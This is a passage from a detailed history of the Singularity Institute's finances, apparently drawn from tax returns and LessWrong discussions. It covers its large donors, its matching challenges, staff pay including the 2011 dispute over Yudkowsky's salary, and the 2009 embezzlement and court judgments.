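
The institute could hardly have grown as it did without its large donors. Replacing Thiel's $250,000 with gifts of $100 would have taken 2,500 donors a year, and MIRI counts only 4,813 contributors in its entire history up to April 2026. A small charity with an unusual purpose could not expect to find half that number every year, and trying would have taken up much of its staff's time. When Amy Willey told Karnofsky that receipts would be higher for 2010 than for 2009, her reason was that she could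 think of more large donations.

The institute saved part of its large gifts in 2010. This was better protection against losing a donor than turning such gifts down to balance its list of donors, which would have been a mistake. But in 2011 it spent slightly more than it received, even though losing a single donor could still have hurt it.

### The cost of staying in Silicon Valley

Reinhart also suggested that the institute move to "a cheaper part of the planet", where low salaries would go further. Some readers agreed. One proposed keeping someone in the Bay Area to network full-time while the researchers lived elsewhere. Another objected that the two groups would have to work together by email, and a third suggested they use Skype.

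People who wanted to stay argued that staff needed to meet collaborators, donors, board members and journalists in the United States, and that flights would use up whatever the institute saved on rent. Its fundraising history gives them some support. After more than four years in Georgia with little money, the institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005 and had Thiel's first match by that December. The move may not have been the reason, since Emerson, who became executive director in 2004, was also working to raise funds.

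A move would have saved little compared with the gifts from Thiel that it put at risk. In February 2011 the four full-time employees' salaries totaled about $226,000 a year. If a move had allowed the institute to cut their pay by a quarter without making them worse off, it would have saved about $56,500 a year, plus something on housing for the fellows. Thiel's gifts were worth more than four times that, so even a one-in-four chance of losing him would have outweighed the expected savings.

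Being in Silicon Valley probably mattered most for finding the first big donors and for the Summit, and it mattered less once LessWrong was bringing in new donors. Thiel might have kept giving even if the institute had moved. Tallinn seems to have come to the Bay Area as a visitor, and most of the larger donors in the 2013 survey had discovered the institute on a website, which they could have done wherever its office was.

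### Donors on the board

By 2011 the institute had replaced much of its board. According to a commenter on Reinhart's review who knew about the institute's financial controls, the five members were Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors. The commenter did not name the donors. Thiel sat on the separate advisory board, which does not show that he was one of the three.

This arrangement clearly helped oversight. Vassar and Yudkowsky drew salaries from the institute, and the donors could outvote them on pay or the budget. The donors also had a personal reason to care about waste, since some of the money had been theirs. Board members could by then check the institute's bank accounts online.

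The donors were less likely to question the institute's purpose. People who have just given a charity a large sum usually believe in its work, and some of these donors may have first learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky. They could be strict about expenses and still accept his views on which research mattered. An outside expert who had not donated would have been a better check on those views, but all five seats belonged to people who either worked for the institute or had recently funded it.

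A large donor on a board has more influence than their single vote gives them. The other directors know that the donor may stop giving after a decision they dislike, and in 2011 the institute could not easily have absorbed the loss of a major gift. Under the rules for Form 990, a director can still count as independent no matter how much they have donated.

Donors still sat on the board after the institute changed its name. The return for 2014 on ProPublica lists Evans as chairman and Kevin Fischer, who also appears on MIRI's list of contributors, as treasurer. Neither was paid. Vassar was still a director but no longer received a salary, so Yudkowsky was the only paid director.

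## Matching challenges

The institute often raised money through matching challenges, in which one or more backers promised to match other people's gifts up to a limit. Thiel's first known support came this way, and a later challenge brought in $250,000 over the winter of 2010–11. A matched $100 gift brings a charity an extra $200 only if the backer would otherwise have kept the second $100, and many of the institute's backers already supported it.

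### How a match works

Suppose a backer pledges up to a cap, M, and other people give a total of D before the deadline. In a one-to-one match the backer adds a dollar for each of theirs until the backer's payments reach the cap, so the charity receives:

D + the smaller of D and M

MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) describes an offer by Tallinn and Evans to match every gift made by 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. Gifts totaling $80,000 would have brought in $160,000 with the match. Gifts totaling $150,000 would have brought in $275,000, because the last $25,000 would have been unmatched.

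Thiel also sponsored a match with no shared cap, so one guest's gift could not use up the money available to match another's. His foundation invited wealthy guests to an event called "Breakthrough Philanthropy" and offered to match their gifts to eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute, made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* contains the reporter's guess that 200 people came, which would put the most Thiel could have owed the institute at about $200,000.

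### The campaigns

The table lists the matching challenges and similar appeals from 2004 to mid-2012. Dashes mark unknown entries. The institute also ran matching appeals in the winters of 2012 and 2013.

| Dates | Backers | Cap or goal ($) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2004 | — | — | $35,000 raised |
| 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 | Peter Thiel | 100,000 | Met; $200,000 with the match |
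| From 10 May 2007 | Thiel, possibly with others | 400,000, probably counting both sides | Probably missed |
| December 2009 to 28 February 2010 | Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim, Robert Lecnik | 100,000 | Met; $200,000 with the match |
| 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans | 125,000 | Met; $250,000 with the match |
| Summer 2011 | 19 backers, including Evans, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell | 125,000 | — |
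| End of 2011 | — | 100,000 | A fifth raised by late December |
| Until 31 July 2012 | — | 150,000 | $70,000 raised by some point in July |

*Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of a Wikipedia article, is the source of the 2004 figure and calls the appeal the Fellowship Challenge Grant. Emerson's bulletin that May listed a "2004 Challenge Grant Challenge", which may have been an earlier stage of the same appeal. It isn't clear whether the $35,000 includes the backers' share. Either way, it was a large sum for the institute, which ended the year with $32,450 and would have had nothing left if it had spent the same amount without the appeal.

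Writers call the 2005–06 campaign a $100,000 challenge, or a $200,000 challenge if they count Thiel's half. The institute planned to spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and the first Summit.

The same ambiguity makes the 2007 appeal hard to interpret. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), based on news from a reader called Tyler, presumably Emerson, described a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, quotes a backer, evidently Thiel, who had pledged $200,000, plus $50,000 more if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* describes his share as half of $400,000 in matching funds, which would mean that other backers had pledged the rest. But the $200,000 figure for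 the institute's previous challenge included both the matching funds and the donations, so the $400,000 was probably Thiel's $200,000 plus the same amount from donors.

Reinhart found only $125,000 in donations from Thiel in 2007. If Thiel paid exactly what the match required, other donors also gave $125,000, and the campaign raised about $250,000. He evidently didn't owe the bonus, since he would have owed at least $150,000 if the campaign had reached half of its goal in time. In 2011, supporters looking back on the appeal also remembered a shortfall, but they disagreed about its size.

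One difficulty with this reconstruction is that Zahra and Cartmell gave $198,000 between them in 2007, which would nearly have filled Thiel's match without other donors. They may have given most of it before May or joined Thiel as backers of the match. Thiel may also have waited until 2008 to pay part of what he owed.

The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge is the best documented. Two of its five backers, Nelson and Jonsson, had each co-written a paper for the institute in 2009. The institute let donors choose which research proposal their gift would support, and anyone giving at least $1,000 could discuss a new topic with Anna Salamon, a researcher there, according to the blog post *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009). The institute said it would pay for some of the projects from general funds anyway, so the choice mattered less than it seemed to. Most donors didn't choose a proposal, and $78,455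 of the $100,000 went to the general fund, according to the final tally in *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*, a LessWrong post. The following winter, a reader asked why the institute had removed the proposals page.

The same post gives the only count of donors for any of these campaigns, and it covers just the last few days. The institute was then $11,840 short of its goal. After the post appeared, 45 people gave a total of $4,500, an average of $100 each, so other gifts must have supplied the remaining $7,340. MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) confirms that the appeal reached its goal on 28 February, the last day.

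The Tallinn–Evans challenge also filled up late. A LessWrong reader noted at one point that it was still more than $31,000 short, and MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced its success on the day of the deadline. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that one of these appeals failed. The institute had raised 47 percent of its summer 2012 goal when a supporter posted *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), and it may well have raised the rest by the end of July.

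The appeal at the end of 2011 was further from its goal when *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* was posted. In the comments, one person worried that the institute had told GiveWell it had no immediate plans for new money. Someone, apparently Muehlhauser, replied that Murray's answers in the GiveWell interview had represented the institute poorly and that it had since published a strategic plan. Another reader gave $1,850.

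### The share of yearly contributions

The 2004 appeal raised at least 35 percent of that year's contributions, since the institute's total receipts were below $100,000. There are no reliable yearly totals for making the same comparison in 2006 and 2007.

The winter campaigns ran across the end of the calendar year, so it is uncertain how much of each belongs to which tax return. If all $200,000 from the 2010 challenge arrived in 2010, it was 26 percent of that year's contributions. If all $250,000 from the Tallinn–Evans challenge arrived in 2011, it was 38 percent. A safer estimate combines the two years. The campaigns raised $450,000, so they accounted for at most 32 percent of the $1,420,213 contributed in 2010 and 2011. If the summer 2011 challenge also succeeded, the share could have been as high as 49 percent.

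However, the backers gave half of the money in each case. The other donors in the two winter campaigns gave $225,000, about 16 percent of contributions over the two years. The appeals were an important source of income, but they raised much less than their headline totals from people outside the circle of large donors.

### Does a match double a gift?

A gift leads to extra money from the backer only if the backer is willing to keep any unmatched money and other donors would not reach the cap anyway. The table shows the effect of adding $1,000 to a challenge with a $125,000 cap.

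| Other donors give ($) | What the backers do with unmatched money | Charity's total without the $1,000 ($) | Total with it ($) | Amount added ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Keep it | 160,000 | 162,000 | 2,000 |
| 80,000 | Give half of it anyway | 182,500 | 184,000 | 1,500 |
| 80,000 | Give all of it anyway | 205,000 | 206,000 | 1,000 |
| 130,000 | There is none | 255,000 | 256,000 | 1,000 |

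The two conditions combine. Let p be the share of unmatched money that the backers would give anyway, and q the chance that other people will fill the match. On average, each donated dollar then brings the charity:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − q) dollars

If both are one half, a dollar brings in $1.25. It brings in $2 only if both are zero, and a charity would not want to run an appeal that is certain to fall short.

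In December 2010 MIRI promised that Tallinn and Evans would match gifts dollar for dollar, but did not explain what they would do if donors gave too little. During the earlier challenge, Michael Anissimov had urged readers to give before the deadline "for maximum impact". Both statements described the terms correctly, but a donor could easily have inferred that the matching money depended on their gift. Staff evidently recognised later that matching money does not always depend on other gifts. Timelines notes that when MIRI reviewed its disappointing 2019 fundraiser, the possible reasons included "fewer counterfactual matching opportunities", meaning matches that bring in money a charity would not otherwise get.

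By 2010, supporters were arguing about matching challenges in the comments on *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a LessWrong post that repeated the announcement. One reader asked whether the offer was closer to blackmail, since the backers had money to spare and would withhold it unless others gave. Another replied that the situation was symmetrical. Two people might each prefer to keep a dollar rather than give it to the institute, but be willing to give it up if the institute got two. Neither would give alone, but each would give if the other did, and a match lets them make that deal.

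The argument is sound, but it applies to a fairly narrow group. A one-to-one match changes someone's decision to give only if they value an extra dollar for the institute at between 50 cents and a dollar of their own money. If they value it less, they won't give even with a match, and if they value it more, they will give without one.

Tallinn was probably above it. He wrote in the announcement that the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated", and he later gave the institute far more than this match could have required. Some donors on the other side of the match were probably above it too. One reader gave $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, and promised to look for more. Others fit the argument better. A reader who had never given much offered $500 if someone else gave twice as much. A user called wmorgan then gave $1,000, and a $500 gift followed.

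At least one backer also meant the condition seriously. He had set aside $1,100 for the summer 2011 challenge and planned to give only the proportion that other donors matched. If they reached 80 percent of the goal, he would donate 80 percent of his money and spend the rest on a party. His employer would match his gift, so each dollar he matched could bring in two more. But his plan was not binding, and $1,100 was less than 1 percent of the $125,000. The backers also included Helm, the institute's fundraising coordinator, who seems unlikely to have kept his share if the appeal failed.

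Thiel's 2007 pledge may be the best example of a match that depended on other donors. If he promised $200,000 but paid $125,000 because other donors gave too little to earn the rest, each additional dollar from them would have brought another from him, up to the cap. In that case, the institute also missed out on $75,000 that he had been prepared to give. This is an awkward trade-off for a small charity, because a conditional match can leave it short of money, but the appeal is misleading if the backer will pay regardless.

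Matches can also affect when people give without changing how much they give. One LessWrong reader had made an annual donation a few days before the Tallinn–Evans challenge opened, and promised to make the next year's donation, of at least $1,000, before the challenge closed. Another resolved to check for upcoming matches before giving to anything. Gifts timed this way help fill the match, so they can bring in the backer's money, but they leave less for the charity to collect later.

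### Evidence from field experiments

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, the economists Dean Karlan and John List (2007) tested whether the offer of a match persuades other donors to give more of their own money, using letters to more than 50,000 past donors to an American political charity. A randomly chosen third received an ordinary appeal. The rest received the same appeal with a match of one, two or three dollars for every dollar they gave.

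The match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. It also raised the average received per letter by 19 percent, from about 81 to 97 cents, not counting the matching money. Offering two or three dollars for each dollar given worked no better than offering one, which would be surprising if people responded to a match as they would to a lower price.

If the same increase applied to the Tallinn–Evans challenge, the donors who gave $125,000 would have given about $105,000 without it, so the match drew about $20,000 extra from them. If Tallinn and Evans would have given their $125,000 anyway, that $20,000 was the whole benefit. But people who received a letter from a political charity may have behaved quite differently from LessWrong readers, who discussed the appeal in public and often announced how much they had given. One reader said that other people's donations had created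 "great social pressure" to add a little extra.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir (2011), in *Small Matches and Charitable Giving*, wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors to another charity and found only weak evidence that matching worked. It tended to increase giving among people who still gave regularly, but had no effect or a negative effect on those who had stopped. This suggests that matching suited the institute better than the average result implies, since its appeals mainly reached people who already followed its work.

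For *Matched Fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul wrote to regular visitors to the Bavarian State Opera about a charitable project. They told some that a donor had already made a large gift and offered others a match from the same donor. People gave more of their own money when they heard only about the large gift. Tallinn and Evans could likewise have given $125,000 at the start and asked readers to join them. Judging by the opera experiment, this might have raised more, and readers would not have had to wonder what the two would do with any part of the $125,000 left unmatched.

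Even if its backers would have given the money anyway, the institute had another reason to want many small gifts. They helped it pass the public-support test, which counted gifts from any one donor only up to 2 percent of total support. The institute once told supporters that it was running short of public support. If total support over the test's four-year period were $2 million, only the first $40,000 from each donor would count. A single gift of $125,000 would add $40,000 to public support, while 125 gifts of $1,000 from different people would add the full $125,000. By attracting small donors, a challenge could make it safer for the institute to keep accepting large gifts from people like Thiel.

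## Staff and pay

The Singularity Institute spent about a third of its budget on wages in each of 2010, 2011 and 2012, although the budget doubled over that time. Many of the people who worked there were not on the payroll, and some of the remaining budget went to paying them. In February 2011 the institute counted four full-time employees, but roughly 13 to 17 people had regular duties or a place in its shared house.

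The table gives approximate headcounts for several dates. "Other named staff" had a title or regular duties but were unpaid or had unknown pay arrangements. The table excludes ordinary volunteers because there is no count of them.

| Date | Employees or grant-holders | Other named staff | Fellows and interns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2002 | 1 | at least 1 | — |
| April 2004 | 1 | 2 | — |
| Summer 2008 | at least 1 | at least 2 | at least 11 |
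| Summer 2009 | at least 1 | at least 3 | 15 |
| February 2011 | 4 | 3 | 6 to 10 |
| December 2011 | probably 5 | 3 | — |
| March 2013 | at least 3 | at least 2 | — |

### From one researcher to a small staff

For its first few years the institute supported one researcher, Yudkowsky, through grants. Reinhart noticed a statement on the returns that no public funds went into these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer. If "public funds" meant gifts from ordinary donors, someone close to the institute must have funded the grants separately, which would fit the Atkinses' likely role as early backers. If it meant government money, the statement does not show who paid.

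Most of the other people involved were probably volunteers. According to Timelines, the institute appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and set up a volunteers' mailing list a month later. Dmitriy Myshkin led work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build an AI, which the institute cancelled in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and an executive director.

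The institute first found its director, Tyler Emerson, who specialised in nonprofit management and fundraising and took the post in March 2004. A month later he announced Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for the previous two years, as advocacy director. The institute can't have paid the three of them much, since it took in less than $100,000 that year.

Ben Goertzel became director of research in 2007 and led the institute's work on OpenCog, an open-source AI project it had helped to start. Eleven interns joined the project in the summer of 2008, funded by Google's Summer of Code program. Someone answering for the institute later wrote that Goertzel had never received a salary from it, and that Emerson had simply wanted to fund one of Goertzel's projects. A reader objected that "Director of Research" was a confusing title for someone in that position, and was told that Emerson had made a mistake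 in giving it to him. Goertzel gave up the post in 2010, after Emerson had left and the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

Emerson's successor, Michael Vassar, had an MBA and came from a music licensing firm. He told MIRI's supporters in an introductory post in February 2009 that he was dividing his time between Manhattan, where he lived, and Silicon Valley. He planned to recruit more research fellows and to find outside scholars who deserved grants. Anna Salamon was already working with the institute on forecasting.

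The institute also sought unpaid help. Early in Vassar's presidency, it said in *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* that it mostly wanted older people who had already succeeded at something, though it would consider promising younger ones. One reader replied that they had tried volunteering for Yudkowsky before, but it had ended badly for outside reasons. They hadn't seriously considered trying again, mostly because they didn't understand the institute's short-term goals.

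Amy Willey started as an intern in September 2009. She became chief compliance officer that December, partly because she had uncovered the theft, and chief operating officer in April 2010.

### The Visiting Fellows program

The fellowship program began when 15 LessWrong readers spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara, working on projects meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster (Salamon 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*). In December 2009 the institute began taking fellows year-round. Applicants emailed Salamon a résumé and a few sentences about why they wanted to come. The institute normally covered fellows' costs. Offering to pay their own costs might help borderline applicants but would not guarantee them a place.

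Fellows did research and odd jobs. The LessWrong version of the invitation, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, listed work on decision theory and on anthropic inference, which means reasoning from the fact that one exists to observe something. It also listed helping to edit and publicise *The Uncertain Future*, a website where visitors could build their own forecasts of technological change. Fellows were also expected to help at the 2010 Summit.

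By early 2011 Jasen Murray was running the program. The fellows were then trying to model friendliness in AI and thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations. In a comment on Karnofsky's interview notes, Murray added that they had worked on a formal version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its evidence. He also wanted to train the fellows, and in *Call for Volunteers* he looked for people who could teach them unusual skills such as yoga and the Alexander technique, a method of improving posture and movement.

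It is unclear how many people the program's $15,000 a month supported. Karnofsky's notes contain two versions of the terms. In one, all the fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month. In the other, only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received the stipend, and everyone else got just room and board.

An estimate from the institute's recruiting of fellows helps here. It put living expenses and travel at about $1,000 per person per month. If every resident also had a stipend, the budget would cover:

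$15,000 ÷ ($1,000 + $1,500) = 6 people

If only three had one, it would cover:

($15,000 − 3 × $1,500) ÷ $1,000 = 10.5 people

The house therefore probably held between six and ten people, including Murray.

This difference affects how plausible it is that the program had almost paid for itself in donations, as staff claimed. A fellow who received only room and board cost about $3,000 for a three-month stay. If one in three of these fellows later took a well-paid programming job and gave $9,000, the donations would cover all three stays. That assumption is optimistic but not absurd. The three people on stipends, who were closer to junior researchers than to guests, together cost about $90,000 a year. It is much harder to believe that donations covered that cost too. Staff may have been thinking mainly of the short visits, although the $15,000 figure they gave was for the whole program.

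The program was also a cheap way to try out possible researchers. Hiring a researcher at Salamon's salary for three months would have cost $9,000, three times as much as hosting a fellow. De Blanc was a visiting fellow in 2009, and by February 2011 the institute described him as a research fellow. The program in this form ended in March 2011, and the institute replaced it with a summer training camp.

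### Who worked there in February 2011

Karnofsky's interview gives the clearest account of the staff at any one time. The table shows what he learned about pay and duties, with stipends converted to a yearly rate.

| Person | Yearly pay ($) | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 80,000 | Two books on rationality |
| Michael Vassar | 60,000 | Planning the Persistent Problems Group |
| Amy Willey | 50,000 | Chief operating officer |
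| Anna Salamon | 36,000 | Getting the institute's ideas into academic publications |
| Jasen Murray | 18,000, plus room and board | Running the fellows program |
| Peter de Blanc | 18,000, plus room and board | A paper and a demonstration for an AI conference |
| Steve Rayhawk | 18,000, plus room and board | A demonstration for the same conference |

The Persistent Problems Group was Vassar's plan for a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on everyday subjects such as nutrition. Staff were not sure it would belong to the institute. Vassar, who was president and had the second-highest salary, was therefore spending at least some of his time on a project that had little directly to do with AI. Staff argued it would show the group's general competence. Some LessWrong readers who saw the notes were puzzled, and one said the conversation as a whole had left them less hopeful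 about the institute.

If room and board cost about $1,000 a month, the fellows Murray, de Blanc and Rayhawk each cost the institute around $30,000 a year. That was not much less than Salamon, whom the institute listed as a full-time employee. It did not list the three fellows as employees.

At least three other people were missing from the list. Carl Shulman was working with Salamon on academic publications, Anissimov handled the media, and Louie Helm was raising money. It is unknown whether or how the institute paid them.

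The institute had four full-time employees, or seven people including the three on stipends. Adding Shulman, Anissimov and Helm makes ten, and the other residents of the house bring the total to between 13 and 17, or slightly fewer if one of those three lived there. Four was far too low for a donor who wanted to know how many people the institute was supporting. But 17 would overstate its size, because most of the extra people cost much less than a salary and stayed for only a few months.

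### The dispute over Yudkowsky's pay

Two months later, in April 2011, the salary at the top of this list became the subject of an argument on LessWrong, where Reinhart had posted a draft of his review. He had found $95,550 in pay for Yudkowsky in the officers' section of the 2009 return. The institute had also listed $83,934 as the cost of Yudkowsky's writing. Reinhart mistook this for an extra payment, which would have brought Yudkowsky's income for the year to $179,484.

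One reader, who had donated before, called this "pretty shocking" and the worst thing they had ever learned about the institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his standard salary in 2009. Reinhart rechecked the form, found that he had counted the same money twice, and apologised. Another reader said they had never donated before, partly because they had inferred high salaries from the institute's large income and small staff. They now gave $10, partly to punish themselves for their bias.

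This still left the $95,550. Because of the payroll company's mistake with his January 2010 salary, the figure should cover 13 months. The arithmetic supports this:

$95,550 ÷ 13 = $7,350

The total divides exactly by 13, so it probably consists of 13 equal payments. Twelve of them make $88,200, which is the best estimate of his real salary for 2009.

The figures for 2008 and 2010 are also consistent with an extra month's pay in 2009. Reinhart's draft showed Yudkowsky's pay rising 7.8 percent in 2009, which implies that he received about $88,600 in 2008. Without the extra month, his pay barely rose, and Reinhart quoted Yudkowsky's recollection that his salary stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. In 2010 he would have received only 11 payments, or $80,850, close to the $80,000 figure that staff gave Karnofsky. The $83,934 figure is about 5 percent less than a full year's salary. The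 institute may have charged the rest of his time to administration.

Some readers still thought the pay was high. One asked how Yudkowsky spent his disposable income. He answered that he spent it on a large air-conditioned home and healthy food for himself and his girlfriend, that the Bay Area was expensive, and that he was not saving for retirement. Critics could also cite the 20 percent raise that Reinhart had found for 2008, which was real, unlike the supposed 2009 raise.

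Another reader tried to show that the pay was modest. They assumed that a quarter of the $95,550 was benefits and other employment costs, which left a salary of $71,662, or $49,957 after taxes. The reader and their wife lived frugally on about $35,000 a year in a city where rent was apparently half that in Redwood City, near San Francisco. The reader thought that the difference in rent accounted for the other $15,000, and suggested that Yudkowsky could save about $6,000 a year in tax by marrying. Yudkowsky replied that his salary was his own to use and that he would not answer further questions of this kind.

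The calculation probably understated Yudkowsky's take-home pay. If the $95,550 consisted of 13 salary payments, none of it was benefits. On a salary of $88,200, similar tax rates would have left him about $60,000 a year, or $10,000 more than the reader estimated. That was a comfortable but not lavish income for two people near Silicon Valley. Reinhart had expected a salary of about $70,000, based on what he thought a programmer earned, minus a discount for working at a charity. He thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more in industry.

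The pay gap between Yudkowsky and his colleagues is a better reason for concern than his standard of living. He earned more than twice as much as Salamon and nearly five times the cash stipend of de Blanc or Rayhawk, who were also doing research. A donor might reasonably have asked whether the institute could keep good people at those rates. But cutting Yudkowsky's pay to raise theirs would have been risky, because his writing was attracting many of the institute's new donors. A quarter of his salary, about $22,000, would also have paid for little more than one additional stipend.

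The argument did the institute little visible harm. At least two readers said that seeing its finances had made them more likely to donate.

### Wages on the returns

The returns from 2010 onward give the institute's spending on wages. The last column below is a rough estimate of the number of full-time employees, calculated as total pay divided by $56,500, the average of the four full-time salaries in February 2011. The estimate will be too low for any year in which new staff earned less than this average.

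| Year | Officer compensation ($) | Other salaries and wages ($) | Total pay ($) | Share of spending | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 201,200 | 0 | 201,200 | 31% | 3.6 |
| 2011 | 293,547 | 27,083 | 320,630 | 34% | 5.7 |
| 2012 | 239,592 | 188,729 | 428,321 | 33% | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 221,132 | 80,257 | 301,389 | 43% | 5.3 |

The institute did not explain the zero in 2010, but its officers were probably the only people on the payroll. Yudkowsky's 11 payments, Vassar's $60,000 and Willey's $50,000 add up to $190,850. That is $10,350 less than the reported officer compensation, and benefits could easily account for the difference. On the 2014 return in ProPublica's database, the officer total exactly equals Yudkowsky's and Muehlhauser's pay plus their other compensation.

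Adding Salamon's $36,000 would bring the 2010 total to $226,850, well above what the institute reported. She may have worked as a contractor that year, or the institute may have counted her as an officer but paid her for only a few months. The 2011 figure slightly favours the contractor explanation, because nine months at her rate would be $27,000, almost exactly the $27,083 in other wages. That amount could equally be someone else's part-year salary. Staff described her as a full-time employee that February, but people often call anyone who works somewhere every day an employee. The institute itself attributed the theft to "a contractor" on its 2009 return and to "two former employees" in 2012.

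Anissimov was probably off the payroll too. The institute had hired him as media director in early 2009, so a regular salary for him in 2010 should have appeared on one of the two lines, and the officer total leaves little room for it.

Reinhart found that officer compensation fell steadily for several years up to 2009 while donations grew, and he took this as a sign of careful management. But the institute may have been spending just as much on people, because during those years it lost Emerson and began to rely on fellows, whose costs appeared elsewhere.

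Wages for staff other than officers rose by $161,646 in 2012, enough to pay nearly three more people at the average salary or four at Salamon's. Some of the people added to the payroll had probably worked there already, perhaps as contractors, whose move onto the payroll would raise wages without changing the number of people doing the work. Officer compensation fell by $53,955 that year, close to the $60,000 Vassar had been earning before he left.

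### Muehlhauser's staff and the departures of 2012 and 2013

Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, the month of the argument over Yudkowsky's pay. He later wrote that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". By November he was executive director, having gone from intern to the top of the organisation in seven months, as Willey had. Such fast promotions suggest that the institute had few experienced managers to choose from, although it had been able to watch both people at work first.

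His first monthly report, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), describes the work of seven people. Muehlhauser, Willey, Anissimov and Helm covered management, the Summit, publicity and fundraising. Yudkowsky, Salamon and Shulman were the researchers, but Yudkowsky and Salamon also spent much of the month planning the organisation that became the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser did some research himself, writing an overview article with Salamon. Even so, the institute's staff spent most of their time on work other than AI research.

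MIRI also mentioned research associates, who contributed to its work but were not necessarily on staff. One of them, Daniel Dewey, was at Oxford by 2013. The new treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, was a long-time donor from outside the organisation.

Vassar, the institute's president, left at the start of 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that researched the medical literature for individual patients. According to a magazine account quoted in Timelines, Tallinn joined him in the venture and Thiel put in $500,000, twice what Thiel had given the institute over the year to February 2011. Both men were among the institute's most important donors. Their backing of MetaMed does not seem to have cost the institute much, since its contributions rose in both 2012 and 2013.

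The other departures followed from the sale of the Summit and the move towards mathematical research. Willey left around the time of the sale. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) attributed Anissimov's departure that January to the sale and a change in communications strategy. Muehlhauser thanked Anissimov for seeing that nobody was handling public communications and taking on the work without being asked. Anissimov continued to volunteer, as he had before he first joined the staff nine years earlier.

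Ioven Fables, the executive assistant, left the payroll in April 2013 after 11 months. MIRI (2013) said he might still do occasional contract work. Anissimov, who had also left the payroll, may also have continued to work for MIRI.

Helm was by then deputy director, and Kaj Sotala was writing for MIRI as a researcher. MIRI still depended on volunteers for some basic tasks. Since the autumn of 2012, they had recorded their hours on a website that gave them points. In the newsletter that announced Fables's departure, MIRI appealed for volunteer proofreaders and called proofreading its biggest bottleneck. Several research articles, including one by Yudkowsky, were waiting to be proofread. It was strange for MIRI to save money this way, since it had ended the previous year with $752,290 and a few thousand dollars for freelance proofreaders would probably have cleared the backlog.

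MIRI was also beginning to bring in researchers for weeks at a time instead of hiring them. Its November 2012 workshop had four participants, including Yudkowsky. Its April 2013 workshop had Yudkowsky and 11 visiting researchers from North America and Europe, more people than MIRI is known to have had on staff at the time.

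## The theft discovered in 2009 and the controls that changed

In November 2009 the Singularity Institute found that someone with access to its bank accounts had been stealing from it. It later put the loss at $118,803. The institute told at least some of its supporters within weeks, though readers of LessWrong did not begin asking about the theft there until 2011.

### From the discovery to the court judgments

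The suspect was a contractor whose job required access to the accounts. Timelines credits Amy Willey, then an intern, with discovering the theft. Its source is a message Willey herself sent more than twelve years later, but nobody seems to have disputed her account, and her promotion the month after the discovery supports it.

The police made an arrest in December. The Almanac (2009), a weekly newspaper for Menlo Park and nearby towns, listed it in its police reports on 23 December. The entry gives the date as 10 December and the charges as embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy, in connection with a $51,000 loss at the institute's address. The column included a reminder that people are presumed innocent until convicted.

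Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, emailed supporters the same month. According to a LessWrong reader's later summary, Vassar wrote that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, that it had to limit what it said while legal action was pending, and that anyone with questions could write to him. The reader wasn't sure whether the email went only to donors or to everyone who received the newsletter.

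The institute reported on its 2009 tax return that a contractor had misappropriated its assets. The return was the first public record of the full $118,803. The theft had also appeared in a newspaper and an email by April 2011, when Brandon Reinhart posted a draft of his financial review on LessWrong, but few people had noticed. One reader of the draft was surprised that nobody else had brought it up and found it hard to imagine how anyone could steal so much.

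The institute had still done little to inform the wider public. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the charity, citing the lack of public statements about the theft as one concern. This concern was fair, because a new donor would not have received the 2009 email and was unlikely to read a tax return.

In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, said the institute had won stipulated judgments, in which a court makes terms accepted by both sides binding, for much of the money and had upcoming court dates for the rest. Two months later, Muehlhauser (2012) reported in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that the institute had judgments against two people for the full amounts and had recovered "several thousand dollars".

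The institute probably did not recover much more by the end of 2013. In ProPublica's figures, its "other revenue" was zero from 2010 to 2012 and $3,079 in 2013. Its closing balances for 2012 and 2013 were also $2,000 and $5,609 higher than its surpluses explain. If all of this was repaid money, it came to $10,688, or 9 percent of the loss. This is only a rough guide, because the institute could have recorded repayments elsewhere, such as by subtracting them from its expenses. But a low recovery is also plausible because people who embezzle money have often spent it and may be unable to pay a judgment in full.

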